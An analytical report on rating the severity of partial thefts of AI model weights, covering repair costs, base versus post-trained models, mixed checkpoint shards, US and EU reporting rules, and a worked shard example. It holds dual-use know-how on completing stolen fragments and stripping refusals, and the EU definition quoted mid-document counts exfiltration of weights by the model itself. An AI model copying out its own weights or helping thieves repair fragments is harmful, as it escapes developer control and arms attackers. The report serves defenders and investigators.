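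The cost of finishing the training depends on how much of it remains. Finishing a $500 million run would cost about $20 million if 4 percent remained, which is roughly the share of steps that Olmo 3 spent after its first stage. It would cost $100 million if a fifth remained, as when NVIDIA began lowering the learning rate. The thief would also need suitable data. Some is public, because the developers of what *Apertus* (2025) calls fully open models release their training recipes, datasets and code along with the weights. But public data might not work as well as the developer's own.

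An unfinished model may be a better starting point than a finished one for a thief who plans to retrain it. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that very long pre-training can make models more fragile, so later changes to their weights do more damage. The damage was worst when the new task differed a lot from the original training. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models also respond better to fine-tuning if the developer never lowered the learning rate during pre-training. A checkpoint from before the final phase can therefore score worse than the finished model but perform better after fine-tuning.

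Investigators can judge the worth of a stolen mid-training checkpoint more reliably by post-training it and testing the result. A few tests on the checkpoint itself aren't enough. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) tried to predict how well a base model would do as an agent after post-training from tests of the base model. The scores rose with mid-training, but they did not follow the final results closely enough to guide decisions about the training recipe.

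### What a base model lacks

The clearest measurements of what post-training adds are in mathematics. According to oaoage, reinforcement learning raised the largest Olmicro model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 37.4 to 77.3 percent. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for Olmo 3 7B, which scored 42 percent as a base model and 75 percent after reinforcement learning. On this test, a thief with only the base model would seem to have about half of the finished model's ability.

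Wang and colleagues then closed the gap without any training by fixing the first two tokens of every answer and letting the base model write the rest. Olmo 3 7B scored 78 percent when its answers began with a period, two line breaks and the word "Okay". A different opening raised Qwen3-14B from 72 to 87 percent. They found these openings by trying 20 likely candidates on 30 practice problems and keeping the one that gave the most consistent answers, so they didn't need to know which answers were right.

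Reinforcement learning seems to have had much the same effect. It raised the probability of the effective opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the trained model and the base model made mostly the same next-token predictions.

The method depends on what the model has already been trained on. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83 percent of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues reran part of mid-training twice, once with the original text and once with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. When answers had to open with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text scored 2.4 percent, and the one trained on the changed text scored 37.2 percent. The original opening helped somewhat even before mid-training, but a checkpoint from before then would have been trained on much less of the reasoning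 that the opening elicits.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or draw it out?

Researchers disagree about how widely this result holds, and the answer affects how much a stolen base model is worth. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that the base model already has, the thief can probably get most of them cheaply. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the thief must repeat that training or get the abilities some other way.

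One argument for the first view is that the method can only reward answers the model already produces. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before the training and right afterwards. The base model's success rate on a single random attempt was 23.5 percent, but it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides a different kind of supporting evidence, from post-training in general. For every base model in the study, simple classifiers could tell from the model's internal states whether a negated statement was true, with almost perfect accuracy. Several of the models still answered poorly when asked, and post-training corrected their answers. But on average, post-training made six models worse at telling human writing from AI writing.

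*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives evidence for the opposite view. It argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at the small steps it can already do, which lets it produce long solutions that the base model could not. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, a model that got each step right 95 percent of the time solved the whole problem about 60 percent of the time. A base model that got each step right only 60 percent of the time would solve it about 0.6 percent of the time, too rarely to be relied on, even though it could do every step.

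*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were undetectable in the first checkpoints and clearly present in the last. These patterns may reflect new abilities, but their appearance does not prove it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that after accuracy had seemed to level off, 2,000 further training steps raised it from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. It concludes that short training mostly draws out ability the model already has, and that long training can add a modest amount.

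*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reaches a compromise in which training sharpens what the base model already does well and may open up new abilities in tasks it can only just manage. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which tests rival explanations on hard competition problems, attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make. So the easier the thief's task, the more a base model is worth. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics and from models far smaller than those at the frontier. Frontier developers train models to act as agents over many hours, and giving a base model a good opening is much less likely to replace that training.

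The cost of repeating the reinforcement learning varies widely. Data Phoenix reports that Ai2 extended this training for Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of 32 billion parameters, by 21 days on 224 processors, which is about 113,000 processor-hours, or $226,000 at $2 an hour. The extension raised scores by more than 5 points on a test of competition mathematics and by more than 20 on a test of following instructions. A leading developer's full program would cost far more. If reinforcement learning made up $150 million of a $500 million run, a thief who had to repeat all of it would do better to wait seven months for a free model, since waiting would cost $140 million. A thief who could replace it with $5 million of fine-tuning would save $135 million by using the base model instead of waiting. Developers know what share of their own costs went to reinforcement learning, and investigators should ask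 them for it.

Distillation is a plausible substitute for at least part of the program, though with DeepSeek's R1 it worked better for mathematics than for science. The amounts of text are manageable. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* used 33 billion tokens for its short version of supervised fine-tuning and 100 billion for its full version. In the $500 million example, training on 100 billion tokens would cost about $3.3 million, plus whatever the thief paid for the text.

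A base model's lack of safety training helps a criminal, who has no trained refusals to remove and can add useful skills without adding safeguards. The model may still refuse sometimes, because its training text contains refusals. Wang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B refused both harmful and harmless requests after an apologetic opening, and complied with more of the harmful ones after certain other openings. The advantage is fairly small for a skilled thief, who could remove a finished model's refusals with a little fine-tuning. It matters more if the thief publishes the weights, because people who lack those skills could then use the model.

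### Parts that someone has made incompatible

Shards from different moments add a separate problem, because each part of the model has learned to work with the others as they were at the time. The most discouraging result for a thief comes from Long and colleagues, who deliberately made the parts incompatible to protect a model shared among strangers. Suppose matrix V writes the output of one part and matrix U reads it at the start of the next. They choose a random invertible matrix T and change both:

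V ← V T and U ← T⁻¹ U

The two changes cancel, since V T T⁻¹ U = V U, so the model gives the same answers as before. The participants then discard T and later repeat the procedure with a new one. If a thief combines a V from one moment with a U from another, the changes no longer cancel, and a random matrix remains between V and U.

The researchers did this at every boundary between the layers of Llama 3.2 1B and then joined layers from different moments. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about the same as a model with random weights. They trained it on web text until its perplexity fell to 20, which took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to reach 20 from scratch. The results were similar for Meta's published weights and for a model the researchers had trained themselves. A perplexity of 20 is a modest target, so the experiment doesn't show how much computing a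 full recovery would take. Every boundary was also mismatched, whereas a thief with shards from just two moments might have only one mismatched boundary.

Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps, and all the parts adapt to one another along the way. By contrast, Long and colleagues report that multiplying a weight matrix by their random matrices typically moved it by √2, or 141 percent, of its own size. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 200 steps of fine-tuning to accumulate changes of 0.1 percent. The two measures are not identical, and weights move faster in pre-training because the learning rate is higher, but the difference is more than a thousandfold.

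### Tests of mixed snapshots

Engineers have tested mixed snapshots because they want to save only part of a model each time and still be able to restart after a crash.

| Test | Parts mixed | Distance between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, LLMTailor | Alternate layers | One save, or 50 to 100 steps | Same final error after more training |
| Sun and colleagues, LayerCheck | Each layer's latest saved version | 106 steps on average, at most 1,000 | Final error within 0.54% |
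| Cai and colleagues | Experts | Up to about 16 saves | Similar error after more training |
| Laubrock | Lower and upper layers | A whole stage of fine-tuning | Fluent text at once |

In the first test, Sun and colleagues took the odd layers of a model from one save and the even layers from the next, then continued fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.9 percent on MMLU, compared with 73.1 percent for an uninterrupted run. When they saved half of the middle layers only a fifth as often, the score fell to 71.6 percent. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better than its uninterrupted run in the same test, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

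LayerCheck saves a layer only after it has changed by a set amount, so a checkpoint can contain layers from different training steps. Sun and colleagues interrupted the training of Qwen2.5-7B at steps 299, 799 and 1,299 and restarted it each time from such a mix. The errors this introduced did not build up over the three restarts.

These tests covered fine-tuning and continued training of finished models, when weights change slowly. The evidence for pre-training from the start comes from *MoC-System* (Cai, Qin and Huang, 2024). Its small model had 16 experts per layer, and each save updated only some of them. Forced restarts every 2,000 steps meant that training repeatedly resumed with outdated experts. The error stayed close to that of a normal run, and average test scores rose from 35.4 to as much as 36.5 percent. Many of those scores were close to guessing, so the tests could hardly have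 detected damage. A fairer check was fine-tuning OLMoE, a working open model, which averaged 64.06 percent after one such restart and 64.09 percent with complete saves.

All of these models had further training after the restart, which a thief might not want to pay for. Laubrock skipped that step when he combined the lower layers of a base model with the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and the reverse, in OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5. Every combination wrote fluent text immediately, and on a test of whether factual statements were true, they performed about as well as the two originals. On the harder task of recognizing AI writing, about a quarter of them scored clearly outside the range of their originals, some better and some worse. A thief with such a mixture would have a working model with a few unpredictable faults.

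The success of checkpoint averaging also suggests that neighboring checkpoints arrange their knowledge similarly, since their average would otherwise be useless. The developers of the German and English model averaged checkpoints about 12,000 steps apart and still got a good model, though the learning rate was very low by then.

Suppose an intruder spends six hours copying a model's shards while its developer trains it, and each training step takes 15 seconds. The oldest and newest shards could be 1,440 steps apart, which is about 0.5 percent of a 300,000-step run. If the copying happened near the end of the run, investigators should assume that the shards fit together well enough to use, or would after a little more training.

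The same gap could matter much more early in training. Long and colleagues point out that weights change drastically then, so old parts soon go out of date, but an early checkpoint is worth little anyway. The harder case is a thief who combines shards from points tens of thousands of steps apart in the middle of pre-training. None of these experiments covers that case, and none mixes slices of the same matrix from different moments.

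A developer that still has the old checkpoints can use them to put together the same combination of shards the thief has, run the resulting model, and measure how much more training it needs.

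## Rating the severity of a partial theft

After a breach, someone has to rate its severity, usually within days and before all the facts are known. The rating can affect how many people work on the response, whom the developer informs and whether it withdraws the model. The argument for a low rating when only part of a checkpoint was stolen is sound if its premises are true, but they are harder to establish than they seem.

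### The argument for a low rating

The argument has three premises:

1. The stolen part does not run as a working model.
2. Repairing it would cost nearly as much as training a new model.
3. The thief will get nothing more.

If all three premises are true, the thief has gained very little. The first alone is weak evidence of this, because a copy that fails today may work after a short round of healing. Some thieves, such as a competitor who wants to see the design, also don't need a working model.

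The second premise is stronger than it needs to be. The argument holds as long as a repair costs more than the thief's cheapest alternative, which is the comparison behind the formula for worth. This makes the argument stronger than it first appears, though less so for an unreleased model than for one already on the market.

It also assumes that severity depends on what the thief gains. A criminal group might earn $5 million with a stolen model that is good at hacking and cost its victims $500 million. This doesn't raise the rating of a fragment that nobody can repair, since a model that never works can't be used to attack anyone. But where repair is plausible, the rating should reflect both the harm the repaired model could do and the money it would save the thief.

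The third premise is about the future, so nothing in the stolen files can confirm it.

### Theft in installments

Suppose a thief takes half the layers of a model in March and the other half in September. Investigators who rate each theft separately might call both of them minor, yet the thief now has the whole model. What the second theft adds is

W(S₁ ∪ S₂, q) − W(S₁, q)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two stolen parts and q is the quality the thief wants. If half a model is worth nothing and the whole model saves the thief $60 million, the first theft adds nothing and the second adds $60 million. Most of the value arrives with the last few files, so each theft from the same model is potentially more serious than the one before.

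A patient thief can keep each transfer small. At 10 GB a day, copying a 2 TB model takes 200 days, and copying a 500 GB 4-bit version takes 50. A finished model's files do not change while the developer keeps it in service, so parts stolen months apart still fit together. Investigators should therefore rate all losses from the same model together, including those that earlier investigations dismissed. They should treat the theft as unfinished until they know how the intruder got in and have closed that route.

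A developer can try to make the remaining files useless to a thief who has the others by changing them with random matrices, as Long and colleagues did, so that they no longer fit the stolen files. The developer would also have to destroy every old copy, including backups, or the thief could steal the missing files from one of them. Long and colleagues did not test the method against a thief who obtains the same layer in both versions and might be able to work out the change by comparing them.

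A partial theft can deserve a lower severity rating than a complete one but a faster response, because another theft could supply the missing part. Locking down the storage comes too late for a model that has been stolen in full. After a theft of 90 percent, it can still protect the last 10 percent, which may be the most valuable thing the developer still controls.

### Time and the live model

Stolen files keep indefinitely, so a fragment that nobody can repair today may be repairable next year. But the thief's alternatives also improve in the meantime, usually faster. Suppose a fragment of an unreleased model needs $150 million of repairs, and that this cost halves every eight months. As in the earlier example, waiting seven months for a free model costs the thief $140 million. After three months, the repair costs about $116 million, but waiting the remaining four months costs only $80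 million. In this example, the fragment never becomes worth repairing.

A sudden advance is more dangerous. If someone published a method in the third month that cut the cost of repair to $20 million, the fragment would immediately be worth $60 million. The possibility of better methods is therefore a good reason to review the rating while the stolen model is still ahead of the free ones, but it hardly justifies rating every fragment high forever. One exception is a thief who wants to attack the original, because the copy stays useful for that as long as the developer keeps the model or a close descendant in service.

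If the thief lacks only the last layers and the developer sells access to the model, investigators should not assume that repair means retraining on ordinary text. In Huang and colleagues' work, an attacker could largely rebuild those layers from the live model's answers.

The developer can look for accounts that began buying large numbers of varied answers around the time of the theft. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, because the thief may have bought the answers earlier or through the resellers that US agencies describe, who mix many customers' requests together.

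### What the count can miss

The low rating also depends on investigators knowing what the intruder took, and logs often don't fully show this. The number of bytes in a network log is a poor guide to how much of the model the intruder took, especially if they could compress the weights first. Even if a log proves that nobody copied a shard from central storage, the intruder may have copied it from another machine.

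Counts of stolen shards can also be too high. An intruder whose connection keeps failing may send the same file twice, so 130 transfers might contain only 100 different shards. A record that someone opened a file does not prove that the contents left the network. Investigators can remove most of these errors by matching each transfer to a named file, its size and ideally its checksum (a short code computed from the contents).

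Gaps in the logs need particular care, because the uncertain files are rarely independent of one another. Suppose the logs for one night are missing and 12 shards may have left during it. Investigators think each shard is as likely to have left as to have stayed. If the shards were independent, the chance that all 12 left would be

(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096

If a single copying program either ran that night or did not, the chance that all twelve shards were stolen is 1/2. The expected number of stolen shards is six whether they were stolen together or independently, so a report that gives only the expected number leaves out the chance of losing all of them.

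### What the law counts as theft of weights

In the United States, state laws in force or about to take effect do not require a developer to report the full or partial theft of model weights unless it kills or injures someone. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include unauthorized access to or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed the bill, limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

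New York's law changed in a similar way. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 covered theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same injury condition as California's law, as does the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following one template.

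The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, has no such condition. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach. It defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by an unauthorized actor or by the model itself.

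| Rule | Does a theft count if nobody is hurt? | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
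| EU code of practice | Yes | Five days | Applies to companies that signed it |

None of these rules sets a minimum share of the model. The three states define a "model weight" as a single numerical parameter, which suggests that a theft of any size could count if it led to an injury. A developer could argue that "the model weights of a frontier model" means the full set. That argument is weaker under the EU definition, which also covers associated assets, a phrase broad enough to include a tokenizer or optimizer state. The developer might still argue that losing a few unusable files was not a *serious* breach.

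Under the injury condition, a partial theft that nobody had to report in January could become reportable in October if a thief repairs the stolen fragment and someone dies in an attack that the repaired model made possible. The developer would first have to recognize that its own model was used in the attack, and heavy retraining would make that harder.

Read literally, the state laws might not cover a checkpoint saved partway through training, because they define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a run will use 2 × 10²⁶ operations in total, the finished model will qualify, but a checkpoint saved 40 percent of the way through will have been trained with only 0.8 × 10²⁶.

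The EU code is better suited to a theft that investigators do not yet understand. A developer only has to suspect a breach "with reasonable likelihood" for the five-day period to start, and it notes in its report whatever it does not yet know. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers also report patterns of "near misses", which the code defines as serious incidents that could have happened but did not, when those patterns seem connected to a serious incident. Several failed attempts to steal from the same storage could be such a pattern.

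Developers' own safety frameworks can fill part of the gap in the American rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. The law leaves most of the details to the company, so whether a partial theft triggers any obligation depends on what each company has promised. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by 2025 tied the protection of weights to how dangerous a model's abilities were. An investigator rating a theft can therefore look up how dangerous the company considered the complete model.

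SB 53 also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A company should therefore test whether the stolen files are useless before announcing that they are.

Two bills in Congress would cover the theft of model weights even if nobody was injured. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers exfiltration of a frontier model's weights. The House's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) also covers attempted theft, if the developer judges that the attempt had "a credible prospect" of obtaining the weights. An interrupted copy would often meet that test, whatever the stolen part was worth. But Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

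California may change its rules sooner. In September, the governor ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 whether to expand incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

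### No public case

By early December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have lost part of a checkpoint to a thief. The miqu leak of 2024 is the closest well-documented event, but that copy was complete.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such thefts do not happen. A developer in California does not have to report one unless someone is hurt, and incident reports to the state are exempt from its public records law. California must start publishing anonymized summaries of incidents from January 1, 2027, and New York a year later, but these will also leave out most thefts of weights because of the injury condition. For now, a rating has to rely on laboratory experiments rather than records of what thieves did with previously stolen fragments.

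### What general incident scales leave out

Governments and insurers already rate cyber incidents. The best-known American system is the National Cyber Incident Scoring System, or NCISS, which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, uses for incidents at federal agencies. According to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an agency that reports an incident receives a risk rating within an hour. LIFARS (2018), a security company, lists the eight categories behind the score:

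- functional impact
- observed activity
- location of the observed activity
- who the attacker is
- information impact
- recoverability
- dependence of other sectors on the victim
- potential impact

Each category gets a score s_i and has a weight w_i. The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, describes the result as a weighted mean between 0 and 100:

score = Σ w_i · s_i, where the weights add up to one

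The score then determines a priority level, from baseline to emergency. The system also accounts for whether separate incidents are connected and should count as one campaign, which is the right approach when a thief steals a checkpoint in parts over time.

An average works badly for partial thefts, though. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* notes that its example settings are not the ones the government uses, so the eight equal weights used here are only an illustration. If a state quietly copied a complete frontier model, the theft would score 100 for the attacker, the information and the potential impact. It would score zero for everything else because no system stopped working, so the total would be 37.5 out of 100. If the state got only a useless fragment and investigators halved the information score, the total would be 31.25, only about six points lower. Investigators could also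 lower the potential impact score, but the scale gives them no way to decide by how much.

These systems work better for data that loses value in proportion to how much is missing. Stealing half of a customer database exposes about half of the customers, but half of a model may be worthless, and a compressed copy half the size may be complete. None of the eight categories covers how much a thief would have to spend to make the stolen data work, or what the thief could use instead. The "Recoverability" category concerns the victim's recovery from the incident.

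Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates severity from 1 to 5 using factors such as the number of people affected and the financial impact, according to IT Brew (2025). On the day weights are stolen, both may be close to zero. Any harm comes months later and may fall on people who have never dealt with the developer.

Investigators can still use a general scale for the rest of the breach, such as damage to the company's systems. The partial theft needs its own assessment, which could supply the scale's score for information impact.

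### A grading for partial thefts

The grades in the next two tables are the author's synthesis of the evidence, not an established standard. The first table gives a starting grade based on which parts the thief has, assuming a finished model at 4 bits per weight or more.

| Starting grade | What the thief has |
|---|---|
| 4, treat as complete | Every weight, including a 32-bit copy inside optimizer files; or all but one layer of a deep model, if it is neither the last nor one of the first |
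| 3, probably repairable | All but a few late or middle layers, up to about an eighth of the total; or all but about one expert in 32 |
| 2, uncertain or costly repair | A copy without its first layers, without an eighth or more of all layers, without a slice of every layer, or without a random quarter of its experts |
| 1, little or no use | Adam's averages without weights; encrypted files whose key is safe; a few scattered matrices |

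The limits are judgments, because no experiment shows that a model missing an eighth of its layers is repairable and one missing a fifth is not. The most relevant tests also used small models and small training budgets. A developer that has tested its own model with the same parts removed should use those results instead of these limits.

The other facts then move the grade, usually by one step each.

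| Fact | Raises the grade | Lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The intruder could also reach a complete 4-bit copy | The weights have about 2 bits each or fewer |
| Training stage | The model is finished or nearly so, and unreleased | The copy dates from the first half of training |
| Likely thief | A state or company with a large cluster, or a seller with such a buyer | A small group with no likely buyer, if repair would be expensive |
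| Live model | Its answers are for sale and the thief lacks only late layers | The developer has retired it, and repair would need its answers |
| Certainty of the count | The logs have gaps, or the intruder may still have access | Investigators have matched every transfer to a file |

For example, a fragment that lacks nine late layers out of 80 starts at grade 3. If the developer sells access to the model, the grade rises to 4. Evidence that the thief is a small criminal group should bring it back to 3 only if the group looks unlikely to sell the files. The EU code describes a serious non-state attacker as about ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million to spend on the operation. Such a group could not pay for a $25 million repair, but it could sell the files to someone who can.

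Some facts affect the grade only in certain cases. A complete copy at 4 bits stays at grade 4 even if a small group holds it, because the group can run it, sell it or publish it. As far as is known, access to the live model makes little difference to a thief who lacks the first layers. Investigators can lower any grade once a free model can do everything the stolen one could, unless the copy could help someone attack a model still in service.

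The grade should go down only when investigators have established a fact, but it can go up on a reasonable suspicion. Suppose that responding at the higher grade costs an extra C, and would prevent a loss of L if the worse reading turned out to be true. The extra response pays off when the probability p of the worse reading satisfies

p > C / L

Spending $2 million on monitoring, extra staff and replacing the remaining files is justified if it would prevent a $60 million loss that has more than about a 3 percent chance of happening. Withdrawing a product that earns $100 million a month costs far more, so it needs much stronger evidence, or the prospect of much greater harm to other people.

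### 130 shards out of 160

Suppose a developer stores a finished 80-layer model as 160 shards of 12.5 GB each, two per layer, numbered in layer order. The model is on sale to the public, and its weights are stored as 16-bit numbers. Investigators confirm that 130 shards left the network and 18 did not, but they cannot account for the other 12. The thief is therefore missing 18 to 30 shards and has 81 to 89 percent of the model.

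That range is narrow, but the rating is not. The table shows four readings of which files are missing.

| Missing files | What the thief lacks | Starting grade | Grade with the model on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18: numbers 141 to 158 | Nine late layers, but not the last one | 3 | 4 |
| 18: numbers 143 to 160 | The last nine layers | 3 | 4 |
| 30: numbers 131 to 160 | The last 15 layers | 2 | 3 |
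| 30: numbers 1 to 8, and one file from each of 22 other layers | The first four layers and half of 22 others | 2 | 2 |

The first row is the worst case for the developer. In it, the thief has all 12 uncertain shards, and a repaired model can probably do without the missing layers. If the repair cost $25 million, as in the earlier example, it would save a well-equipped thief $35 million compared with waiting for a free model.

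The last row is the best interpretation. None of the uncertain shards were stolen, and the thief's copy lacks the first layers and has only 54 complete layers. Nobody has shown how to repair such a copy cheaply. The grade could fall to 1 if the thief turned out to be a small group with no buyer.

The middle rows show what the thief would have if a copy made in numerical order were interrupted. A program that copied files in alphabetical order could leave a different set. If the file names ended in numbers without leading zeros, 100 would come before 20, and the last 18 files on the list would be number 9 and numbers 83 to 99. The thief would then lack eight whole layers from the middle of the model, half of the next one, and half of the fifth layer.

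Missing files damage more layers when they are scattered than when they are adjacent. If 18 files were missing at random, about 17 of the 80 layers would lack at least one of their two files, and the chance that the first four layers were all whole would be about 38 percent. With 30 missing at random, about 27 layers would be damaged, and that chance would fall to about 18 percent.

The uncertain files could also affect the rating far more than their number suggests. Suppose the 18 safe files are numbers 143 to 160 and the 12 uncertain ones, which total 150 GB, are numbers 1 to 12. If the uncertain files were stolen, the thief lacks only the last nine layers and the theft is grade 4. If they were not, the thief also lacks the first six layers and the theft is grade 2.

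The investigators should first find out whether every copy of the 18 missing files is still safe. Those 225 GB would complete the model for a thief who has the other 142 files, so backups and copies on other machines matter as much as central storage. The response team should cut off access to all these copies before anyone finishes the count.

Next they should list the file names in each group and look them up in the index. This may take only minutes, and it shows whether the first layers are among those taken, missing or uncertain. Then they need to know whether the intruder could have reached a smaller complete copy. If someone had prepared a 4-bit version for the company's own servers, it would take up only 500 GB, and it might no longer matter which 16-bit shards were stolen.

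The missing logs are worth days of work only after that. The investigators should look for a common explanation for all 12 uncertain files, such as one program or one stolen account, before giving each file its own probability. Meanwhile, engineers can make two private copies of the model without the missing files, one that keeps the uncertain files and one that also removes them, and measure how well each works before and after a short round of healing. If the two perform about equally well, the gap in the logs matters much less than it seemed to.

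The thief's identity can come last, because it may take months to establish and someone else may hold the files by then if the thief sells them. A developer that has signed the EU code must report the theft within five days of becoming aware of it, but can list the 12 shards as unresolved. California's law would require a report only if the theft led to a death or an injury.
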